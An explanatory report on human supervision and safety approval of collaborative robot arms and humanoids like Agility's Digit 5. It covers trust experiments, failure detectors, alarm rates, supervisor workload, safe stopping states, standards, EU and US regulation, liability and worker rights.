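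Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports 42 volunteers in total, so about 16 must have been in variations of the experiment. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The same team found nearly the opposite in an online simulation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) paid people to walk through a simulated office with a robot guide, then gave them 30 seconds to escape a fire. When the robot had led them straight to the meeting room, 71% followed it to an exit, compared with 24% when it had taken a detour.

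The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the real robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but they didn't test this. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asks how the robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student. A simpler explanation is that the way people had come in was full of smoke, so heading for another exit made sense even for someone who had little trust in the robot. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but it involved very few people.

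In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues studied whether people obey a robot when there is no emergency. They invited 40 people to a house where a robot asked them to do four odd things, including throw away unopened letters and pour orange juice into a plant. Some visitors had already seen the robot misread their choices and drive the wrong way. They rated it as less trustworthy than the others did, but were about as willing to do what it asked. Visitors' willingness depended more on whether they could undo the action.

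The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants complied with the robot's requests. With only 40 participants, that percentage is impossible, but it matches 143 of the 160 requests. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted the participants' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 described following instructions without questioning them, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have been obeying the researchers rather than the robot.

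People seem less obedient in other tests. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes Serena Booth's test of a robot that asked passers-by to let it into a student residence. People on their own let it in 19% of the time, while groups did so in 71% of trials. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner knew of only one other team that had tested a physical guide robot on people in an evacuation. About 12% of those people followed the robot.

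Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, tried to reproduce the effect of errors in two laboratory studies with 160 people. In the first, a robot gave instructions for building a toy car. Its mistakes lowered trust ratings, but not people's willingness to work with it again in a factory or any of three other settings. Whether the mistake was a technical fault or a bad decision made no difference. In the second, people walked closer to a robot that had just knocked over a pile of objects than to one that had made no mistake. The researchers doubt that short, safe laboratory sessions can measure trust well.

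These experiments, like most on trust, are a poor guide to how a supervisor will treat a robot arm after months of working with it. The online ones are especially poor because nobody can get hurt in them. But the experiments with physical robots do show that people who report low trust in a robot don't always behave carefully with it. At the gearbox bench, the closest equivalent would be an assembler who says on a questionnaire that she doubts the arm's choices but still presses the approval button for all of them.

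### When a robot that does more stops working

Supervisors also have to take over when the robot can't continue. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see how well people do this as automation does more of the work. Their analysis ranks each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by people's results, then correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always came with a higher result, and −1 means the reverse. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the analysis in a critique of this kind of research.

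| Result | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation helped while it worked but made things worse when it failed. The losses were greatest when the automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information, with a correlation of −0.90. That figure comes from only two experiments and is based on rankings, so it doesn't measure how large the losses were. In one of the 18 experiments, Li, Wickens and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations for *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*. With more automation, people did better in routine work and reported less effort, but knew less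 about what was going on.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, and report finding no such trade-off in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms. Research on partly automated cars is also mixed. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, while others did not, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025). A gearbox bench is simpler than a control room and may be closer to the laboratory tasks, but nobody should expect the laboratory numbers to hold there.

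The gearbox arm already chooses actions when it proposes them for approval. If people do lose the most awareness when a robot takes over that choice, keeping the approval button protects the assembler's awareness less than it seems to. She would stay better informed if the screen showed her where the brackets were and she picked one herself.

### Losing the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation damages the skills it still depends on. A firm automates a job because the machine does it better, then asks a person to check that the machine does it properly. The person takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine work. But that skill and the knowledge needed to work out what has happened both fade without use. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated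 plant often do well because they used to run it by hand, so the problem may not show for years, until people without that experience replace them.

At the gearbox bench, the assembler who used to fetch every bracket knows that a bent one sits unevenly in the tray. An assembler who has always worked with the arm may notice only that it keeps signaling for help. Fetching a bracket is easy to relearn, but it is hard to relearn how to guide the gripper out of a jam without bending anything.

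A 2014 test with airline pilots supports part of the argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. Supervisors trained only to move the robot arm would therefore be practising the skill that lasts best. They also need practice in working out why the arm has stopped.

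### Alarms when failures are rare

If people can't watch a robot all the time, a program could monitor it and alert them when something looks wrong. Suppose this program detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successful tasks. If 10 out of 1,000 tasks fail, the supervisor will get 9 real alarms and 99 false ones.

| Failures in 1,000 tasks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
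|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its alarms become less believable only because the robot has improved.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. A supervisor who did that here would answer about one alarm in 12. Unless they could tell which alarms were real, they would probably catch at most one of the 9 failures. The firm could easily think it had 90% protection when it had less than 10%.

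A stricter threshold would help. If the detector caught only 70% of failures but gave false alarms in 1% of successes, there would be 17 alarms, 7 of them real. The firm would miss two more failures but avoid 89 false alarms, which is probably a good trade when the failures are dropped brackets. For wrong brackets, the firm would do better to keep the sensitive detector and add a second check, such as a barcode. If the second check had the same error rates as that detector and made its mistakes independently, 18 alarms would remain, about 8 of them real. Sending a picture with each alarm also helps, because a supervisor can dismiss a false one in a couple of seconds without walking to the bench.

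### Detectors for learned policies

A fixed routine is fairly easy to monitor, since any departure from the usual path is suspicious. A learned policy may take a different path every time, so researchers use other signals. STAC samples several actions for the same moment and checks whether they agree. SAFE (2025) looks for signs of failure in the policy's internal calculations. FIPER (2025) combines measures of how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the policy's next action is.

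These methods judge the current situation. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. One part of the system, trained on recordings of successes and failures, scores the current camera images for risk. Another uses the policy's planned movements to predict the first part's view of the scene afterwards, and scores that prediction. An alarm goes off if either score crosses its threshold, so the system can flag a bad movement before the arm makes it. The forecast added about 14 milliseconds to each decision.

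Liu and colleagues compared the methods' balanced accuracy on a real robot. This is the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SAFE | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

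ReAP did best or tied for best on each task, with an average of 0.80, although its lead over SAFE with the plates is too small to matter. If this average meant catching 80% of failures and raising false alarms in 20% of successes, the gearbox bench would get 206 alarms a month, only 8 of them real. The robots in these tests failed in 25–50% of their attempts, so false alarms were much less of a problem. The detectors look useful for a robot in training, but they aren't yet good enough to be the only check on one that fails once in 100 tasks.

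An alarm also has to come in time. In simulation, ReAP's first alarm came on average about 40% of the way through a failed attempt, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the very end. Another method, Diff-DAgger, gave its first alarm after only 16% in one setting, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, meaning it raised alarms in successful attempts almost as often as in failed ones. Timing is hard to judge when the data show only whether the whole attempt succeeded. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers checked recordings frame by frame to mark when the robot first clearly went wrong. In the real-robot tests of ReAP, the alarms didn't stop the robot, so it is unknown how many failures they would have prevented.

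Researchers usually set the threshold from successful attempts, so that only a chosen share of them would cause a false alarm. This is a form of conformal prediction, which KnowNo also uses, and it has the same weakness. If the firm hangs a new lamp over the bench, for example, false alarms may suddenly multiply. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by including deliberately altered scenes when training the detector and setting its threshold. A firm should recheck the false-alarm rate after any change to the bench, which is easy because successful handovers are plentiful.

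### One supervisor, several robots

When robots rarely need help, it is tempting to give each supervisor more of them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed *fan-out* as a measure of how many robots one person can handle. In its usual form, it is the time a robot can work alone divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If an arm works alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 arms.

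This is too optimistic, because it assumes that the supervisor understands each problem immediately and that no two arms have problems at the same time. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the calculation for people supervising simulated drones. The estimated number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, mostly because supervisors were slow to notice that a drone needed attention.

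Suppose it takes the supervisor one minute to reach the arm and work out what has happened, so that each call takes 3 minutes. If calls come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives:

| Arms per supervisor | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts | Arms working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 1.5 minutes | 3.3 |
| 7 | 77% | 4.2 minutes | 5.1 |
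| 10 | 93% | 9.1 minutes | 6.2 |

Going from seven arms to ten adds only about one working arm and more than doubles the wait. It also leaves the supervisor almost no time to check arms that haven't signalled for help and find failures the detectors missed. Four or five arms would be a sensible limit here. The limit should be lower if the arms tend to fail together, for example when low sun shines into all their cameras.

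Ten people each supervised three simulated robots with ThriftyDAgger, so experiments offer little guidance about larger numbers. A firm can measure its own limit by adding one arm at a time and recording how long the robots wait for help and how many failures go unnoticed until final inspection.

It is easy to underestimate the minute a supervisor needs to understand the problem. In a 2014 driving-simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, people who took back control of an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Unlike a moving car, a robot arm can usually wait while the supervisor thinks, but waiting is safe only if the arm has stopped in a safe position. A replay of the last ten seconds would help the supervisor understand the problem sooner.

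### Stopping halfway

A supervisor may want to withdraw the robot's permission to act even when nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, for example because the shift is ending or an inspector has found a bad batch of brackets. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, and points out that stopping midway through a physical action can itself create a risk. Each action therefore needs an approved exit state, the condition the robot should end up in if it loses permission partway through.

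| When the arm loses permission | What an immediate halt would leave | Planned exit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | An idle arm | Stop there |
| Carrying a bracket over the bench | A part hanging above the assembler's hands | Lower it onto a marked spot, then stop |
| Handing over, with the assembler's hand on the bracket | A person pulling against a closed gripper | Hold still and let go when she pulls |
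| Pressing a bearing into a housing | A half-seated bearing that looks finished | Finish the stroke, or back out and reject the housing |

The safety functions take priority over all of these. If the arm would hit someone while lowering the bracket, it makes a protective stop wherever it is. The bracket then hangs in the air until someone removes it, so the gripper should keep its hold if the power fails. A walking robot is harder to stop safely, because it may fall over if it loses power.

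Existing standards may already define some exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, which defines standard states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, but advises firms to verify what these cover. For example, a state called "stopped" doesn't specify where the bracket is.

He suggests testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing is good for finding moments that nobody thought of, but it can miss very short ones. If a handover takes 10 seconds and the release takes 0.2 seconds, there is a 13% chance that 100 random withdrawals will all miss the release. The firm should therefore also withdraw permission deliberately during each phase in its table.

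He also recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors. The delay depends partly on the policy. In the tests for *FailureSpot*, the policy π0 planned 50 actions at a time and carried out five before planning again. At 50 actions a second, a controller that checked its permission only between plans would take up to 0.1 seconds to detect a withdrawal. If it carried out all 50 actions before planning again, it could take up to a second. The network can also fail, so it is safer to grant a permission that expires unless the supervisor's system keeps renewing it. The record should also show who approved the exit and what the robot had permission to do throughout the action.

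### Keeping supervision working

The simplest practice is to rotate supervisors. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. European airports limit staff to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening for the same reason. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with people supervising robot arms, but rotation is easy to arrange when several people already know the job. The new supervisor needs a minute's briefing on recent problems, such as an arm that has been making errors since lunch.

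There is better evidence for planting test faults. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey tested a similar idea in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated adviser in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen it fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into real luggage scans, which keeps threats from becoming too rare and shows which screeners miss them. At the gearbox bench, the firm could mix 20 wrong brackets, each with a hidden mark, into a month's supply. The assembler would then see about 30 faults in 1,000 handovers instead of 10. If she caught 18 of the 20, the firm could estimate that she catches between about 68% and 99% of such faults. Someone has to find every planted bracket before the gearboxes ship, and workers should know about the test, or they will blame the arm for faults it didn't make.

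Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by taking hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested something close to this in 1996, again with simulated engine gauges. After people had watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes, they noticed significantly more of the automation's later failures. Ten minutes is about 2% of a shift, so this looks worth trying on real robots. During that time, the assembler could fetch her own brackets, and the supervisor could free a deliberately jammed gripper and explain the cause.

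Finally, the firm should decide in advance when to lower the robot's autonomy again. It should do so at once after some events, such as a contact above the force limit or a call that nobody could answer within the promised two minutes. For ordinary failures, the firm needs a rule that detects a real decline but is rarely triggered by chance. It could bring the supervisor back to the bench whenever the arm fails three or more times in a block of 100 handovers. An arm that fails 0.5% of the time would trigger that rule in about 1.4% of blocks, or roughly once in seven months at 1,000 handovers a month. If its failure rate rose to 5%, it would trigger the rule in 88% of blocks.

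Such rules are common in quality control, but they don't seem to have been tested as a way of supervising cobots. They depend on an accurate count of failures, so the firm has to keep inspecting a random sample of handovers that set off no alarm. Any supervisor should be able to lower the robot's autonomy immediately, without asking a manager whose production target depends on the robot. Before raising it again, the firm should find the cause of the failures and repeat the supervised run, because a robot that does badly in one block will often do well in the next even if nothing has changed.

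## Approving robots that work without fences

A two-legged robot is much harder to approve for work among people than the gearbox arm, because it needs power to stay upright. When the arm loses power, its brakes lock and it stays where it is. Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, plans to sell a two-legged robot for use without fences, although the safety standard for such machines is still a draft.

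### Agility's plan for Digit 5

Agility unveiled its newest humanoid, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026. According to techAU, it is 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

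Digit 5 uses AI and several sensors to detect people, then walks around them, stops or sits down. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone gets too close. The robot also uses lights and sounds to signal that it is about to move.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* calls this "cooperative safety", meaning the robot shares a space with people and keeps a safe distance from them without relying on barriers. This is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to the arrangement at the gearbox bench, where the arm may touch the assembler. A firm that wants a humanoid to hand brackets to someone would need a different safety case.

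Agility expects early access to begin in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. These dates have slipped. In November 2025, chief executive Peggy Johnson was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. As recently as August 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the first units would reach customers in December. A delay may be a good sign in a safety project, but the current dates are too uncertain to plan a warehouse around.

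### What 65,000 hours behind barriers show

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, which Clubic attributes to earlier models. Those hours are good evidence about wear, breakdowns and quality of work. At one GXO warehouse, for example, Agility says Digit 4 handled more than 100,000 loads with about 98% accuracy. That could mean about 2,000 mistakes, and a customer needs that figure to decide how many people to keep on call.

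The hours are weak evidence about the risk of injury, because the barriers kept people away. A robot that couldn't detect people could have the same injury record behind a barrier as one that always detected them. The hours also come from robots without Digit 5's new legs and safety system.

Even 65,000 injury-free hours among people would be too few. By the rule of three, they would show only that the robots injure someone less than about once every 22,000 hours. If Diez's 150 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would run for almost 1.1 million hours a year, and an injury every 22,000 hours would mean about 50 injuries a year.

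Agility could make better use of Digit 5's time behind barriers by testing its detectors there. While the robot worked inside an enclosure and people walked past outside, engineers could compare its detections with those of a certified scanner. Each person the robot missed would count as a failure, with nobody at risk. Once the barriers are removed, the early customers should record how many hours people spend within falling distance of the robot and how often it falls. Claims Journal and Clubic report the operating hours but not the number of falls, which would be a better measure of the danger.

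### Company statements and independent findings

The published descriptions of Digit 5's safety system come from Agility. The company says that Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment against US workplace safety rules on a customer's production line. If so, an outsider has checked some of Agility's safety work, but on an earlier model that worked behind barriers.

Digit 5 will use an NVIDIA computer to detect people. NVIDIA says that six certifiers, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise its inspection laboratory as part of their certification process. Their recognition may speed up certification, but it doesn't certify the robot. Digit 5 still needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law, before Agility can sell it in the European Union.

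A buyer should ask to see the assessor's report, not just the announcement. The report should give the robot model, the software version, and the measured stopping distances. It should also describe where people were during the tests and what happened when the testers disabled a sensor or a leg joint.

### When cutting the power creates the danger

A category 0 emergency stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. Either can work for the gearbox arm, because its brakes hold it in place afterwards, but a balancing robot may fall if it loses power before reaching a stable position.

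An earlier version of Agility's Digit had its safety controller outside the robot, and the robot could fall when communication failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. The motors now keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A fall would release far more energy than the contacts that cobot standards allow. If Digit 5 toppled like a rigid pole with its weight spread evenly, it would release about 1,100 joules, and its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. These figures are rough because a real robot would bend as it fell. By comparison, SARA shield, the safety layer that Thumm and colleagues tested, allowed only 0.49 joules for a blunt surface that might clamp a hand.

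The risk of a fall also increases the safe distance. In the earlier calculation, 1.05 m was enough for an arm moving at 1 m/s to stop before reaching a person. A robot 1.81 m tall could stop in time at that distance and still fall on the person. It would have to stay further away or sit down before anyone came that close, which may be impossible in a narrow aisle.

Digit 5 can reduce the height of a fall by sitting down, but this takes power, working joints and a clear patch of floor. It also takes balance control, so the safety case can't treat the balancing software as just another part of the policy. An independent safety layer can stop a robot arm where it is, but it has to get Digit 5 safely to the floor before stopping it. If a knee fails or a foot catches on a pallet, the safety layer may have little more than a second to do so.

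### Standards for robots that balance

The standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover these hazards, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is intended to fill the gap. According to ISO, it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

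In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft, a fairly early version that national experts can still change substantially. Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the US industry group A3, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and that publication was planned for around May 2028. That is about five months after Agility expects Digit 5 to be generally available. European standards bodies are preparing to adopt the same text, as DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows.

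Even when Part 1 comes out, it will cover only the robot. A separate Part 2 will cover the application, including the site's layout and the work people do there. These details matter at least as much for a robot that may fall as for an arm. Until Part 2 exists, integrators will have to work out for themselves how wide an aisle should be or where a robot may sit down.

In the United States, A3 is also preparing a technical report, TR R15.108, on the same kind of robot. The report was unfinished when Agility launched Digit 5. Technical reports contain guidance and are not binding, but buyers and integrators could use this one before 2028.

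Research doesn't fill the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to standards, cybersecurity and social questions.

### The case for simpler machines

David Brandt, the technology chief of Universal Robots, thinks factories should use machines built for particular tasks. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, he argues that robots that copy the human body also copy its instability, and points out that a power cut or software error can make a robot weighing more than 30 kg fall over. The robot Digit 5 weighs over four times as much.

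He also argues that complexity makes robots less reliable, because a machine that needs all its parts fails when any one of them does. If each joint has a 99.9% chance of getting through a month without a fault, an arm with six joints has a 99.4% chance, and a robot with 56 joints, the number in Boston Dynamics' current Atlas, has a 94.6% chance. Brandt says a typical humanoid has about 200 degrees of freedom, which seems much too high. The calculation is pessimistic for humanoids, since a robot with a faulty finger may still be able to put down its load and sit.

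Brandt works for a competitor and has an interest in this argument, but his point about falling is correct. Claims Journal also reports that humanoids with legs are riskier near people than similar machines with wheels. Agility's best reply is that one humanoid can do several jobs in aisles and workstations built for people. A firm with flat floors and a single repetitive task gets little from that flexibility and should first ask whether an arm on a stable wheeled base could do the job.

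### What the accident records show

Most recorded serious robot accidents have involved conventional robots. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, often during maintenance.

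Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, and the main injuries included finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The national total is higher, because employers report only the most serious injuries and many states run their own safety programmes outside this database.

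Europe has no equally clear count. Eurostat recorded nearly 3,300 fatal accidents at work in the EU in 2022, but it has no separate category for cobots. In one case in 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany crushed a contractor against a metal plate while he was helping to set it up. Volkswagen said it was a conventional robot that normally worked in a cage.

None of these sources gives an injury rate for cobots. Accident reports often list the machine only as a "robot", and nobody counts the hours people spend beside each kind. If cobots made up 10% of robots and caused 10% of injuries, they would look as dangerous as other robots. But if people spent 1,500 hours a year within reach of each cobot and only 30 hours a year inside the fence of each conventional robot, cobots would cause one-fiftieth as many injuries per hour of exposure. Without data on those hours, a low injury count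 could mean that cobots are safe or that few people work near them.

There is even less evidence for humanoids. In November 2025, the Russian humanoid AIdol fell over on stage at its unveiling in Moscow. The same month, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him for warning that its robots could fracture a skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door near an employee. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Neither the fall nor the alleged malfunction injured anyone. Both are reasons to pay attention to falls and violent malfunctions, but they don't establish how common either is.

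### Approval in the European Union

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, show that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, and attach the CE mark. An integrator who combines a robot with other equipment to make a new machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole machine. For most machines, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself, so a CE mark doesn't necessarily mean anyone else has checked the robot.

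The European Parliament lists six categories that require an outside assessment. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A related category covers machines with such systems built in (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

The meaning of "self-evolving" could decide whether Digit 5's detection system needs an outside assessment. The term ordinarily suggests a system that keeps learning after its sale, but Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters may also count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells such assessments, so it benefits from a broad definition. Manufacturers have the opposite interest, and industry groups asked in a *Joint industry position* for these assessments to start at least 24 months later. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that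 the January 2027 date hasn't moved.

The broad reading fits the word "evolving" less well, but it makes more sense for safety, because a detector that no longer learns can still fail to recognise someone crouching behind a pallet. A buyer can avoid the dispute by requiring an outside assessment in the contract.

The same definition affects how the EU's AI Act treats the robot. An AI safety component in a product is high-risk under the Act only if the product needs an outside assessment. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk requirements for AI in products until August 2028 and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the same date. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), machinery was the only one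 of twelve product sectors to get this exemption.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to adopt new product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| First half of 2027 | Agility plans early access to Digit 5 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk AI rules start for listed uses, including managing workers |
| End of 2027 | Agility plans general availability of Digit 5 |
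| May 2028 | Planned publication of ISO 25785-1 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in other products, and equivalent rules for machinery are due |

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that workers will have no equivalent AI-specific protection in the meantime. The delay is part of the problem, but it also affects other products. Machinery carries a particular risk because nobody has written its new requirements yet, so they could be weaker or arrive late.

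EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full even without a standard for AI. Until such standards exist, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on the state of the art, partly to protect themselves from liability.

### Approval in the United States

No US agency has to approve an industrial robot before a company sells it. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but it enforces this general duty and its rules on guarding machines and isolating them from power during maintenance.

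Industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but OSHA can use them as evidence that a hazard was well known and that employers could have reduced it. According to ANSI, a 2026 addition to R15.08, the US standard for mobile robots, sets out what users must do to operate the robots safely. An employer with a balancing robot can't use the lack of a finished standard as an excuse, because Agility and A3 have both publicly described the danger of these robots falling.

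On both sides of the Atlantic, several organisations have to approve different things:

| Who | What they approve | What their approval leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The robot, its safety functions and planned updates | Hazards of a particular site |
| Integrator | The complete installation, with its tools, tasks and layout | Changes made after handover |
| Employer | Who works there, how they work, and any increase in autonomy | Faults hidden inside the robot |
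| Certifier | A particular version, against particular requirements | Other versions, tasks and sites |

A certifier's approval therefore can't replace the employer's. If a certifier tests Digit 5 on a dry, level floor, the employer still has to consider the wet ramp by the loading dock.

### When an employer raises the autonomy

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires anyone who makes a substantial change to machinery to carry out a new conformity assessment of the machinery affected. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures.

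If the firm with the gearbox arm moves the supervisor across the hall but stays within the limits that the manufacturer and integrator approved, that probably isn't a substantial modification, although the employer still has to assess the new way of working. If the firm instead retrains the policy and the arm now swings past the assembler's face, it has probably made a substantial modification, provided that nobody planned for this and the bench needs a new screen or safety function. Taking down the barriers around a Digit 4 would be an even clearer case.

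The manufacturer should also assess the risks of the updates it foresees and of any intended change in how autonomously the robot behaves. Before giving the robot more autonomy, an employer should therefore get a written statement of which tasks, speeds and software versions that assessment covers. Without one, the two companies may disagree after an accident about what the manufacturer foresaw.

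Turkey published a similar rule in October 2026. A business that significantly modifies a machine there will count as its manufacturer, according to Dünya's *Sanayi makinelerinde kurallar değişti*.

### Who answers for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The directive treats software as a product, and a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. A firm that retrains a robot could therefore become liable for injuries caused by the robot's defects, in addition to paying for a new assessment.

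An injured worker often can't sue the employer. In the United States and Germany, workplace accident insurance usually pays regardless of fault and, in return, mostly protects employers from such lawsuits. A US worker may still sue the robot's manufacturer or integrator, who will probably argue that the employer changed the robot. Regulators can penalise the employer separately for breaking safety rules.

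Who is held responsible for an accident may depend on records. Suppose the arm hits an assembler's hand at 0.3 m/s, although the integrator approved a limit of only 0.16 m/s. If the firm raised the limit, there is a serious case against it. If a software update from the manufacturer raised it without warning, much of the responsibility shifts to the manufacturer. Without a record of the settings, the software version and who approved each change, an investigator may not be able to tell which happened.

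The trade unions give a similar example, in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and no one can tell from the record whether the fault was in the sensors, the training data or the AI. The unions argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the system, rather than pass to the workers beside it. The research on attention supports them, since an employer who removes a safeguard can't reasonably rely on the assembler's vigilance to replace it.

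### What workers can refuse

The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when planning and introducing new technology that affects health and safety, though it doesn't give workers a veto. Consultation can reveal hazards that the integrator missed. For example, the night shift may know that people take a shortcut through the area where Digit 5 is supposed to sit down.

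The directive also protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. US law is narrower. Workers can refuse a task if they reasonably and in good faith believe that it poses a real danger of death or serious injury, and if there isn't time for an inspection. Where possible, they must first ask the employer to fix the problem. A worker who was told to work beside a humanoid that had fallen twice that morning might qualify, but simply disliking having to walk past one would probably not be enough.

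These rights are for emergencies, so they don't help much with an ordinary decision to raise a robot's autonomy. A firm can give its workers more say than the law requires by letting anyone stop the robot without penalty, and by having a worker representative review the test results before the firm removes the barriers. The representative should see the failures as well as the average result.

### What the robot records about people

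A robot that detects people also collects data about them. Its cameras may record when workers arrive and how often they take breaks, and its logs may record who intervenes most. In the EU, data protection law requires employers to have a legal basis for using such data and to collect no more than they need. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

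Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't mention trust, but a robot that estimated a worker's trust from their face or heart rate could come close to what the ban covers. From December 2027, AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers will count as high-risk, and employers will have to tell workers before using them.

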